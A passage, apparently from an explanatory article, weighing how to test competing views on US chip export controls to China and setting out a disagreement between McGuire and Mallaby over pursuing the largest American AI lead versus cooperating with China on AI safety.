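The events that would count against Huang's position have largely happened already, though Beijing could still change its mind. Allen's view may be tested first, with V5. But a larger lag could also be due to the crackdown on distillation, so evaluators would have to compare several models before they could attribute the lag to the chips.

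People would still disagree about aims even if they all accepted the same figures. McGuire wants the largest possible American lead, whatever its exact size. Mallaby worries more about terrorists and rogue states getting powerful AI, and thinks the United States may have lost a partner in preventing this by treating China as the main threat. McGuire doubts that China would have cooperated in good faith, because its leaders see arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union. When Mallaby visited Chinese academics and lab leaders, he found more interest in AI safety than McGuire's view would suggest. McGuire acknowledges that rivals can still cooperate on some things. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow quietly worked together on devices to stop anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon.
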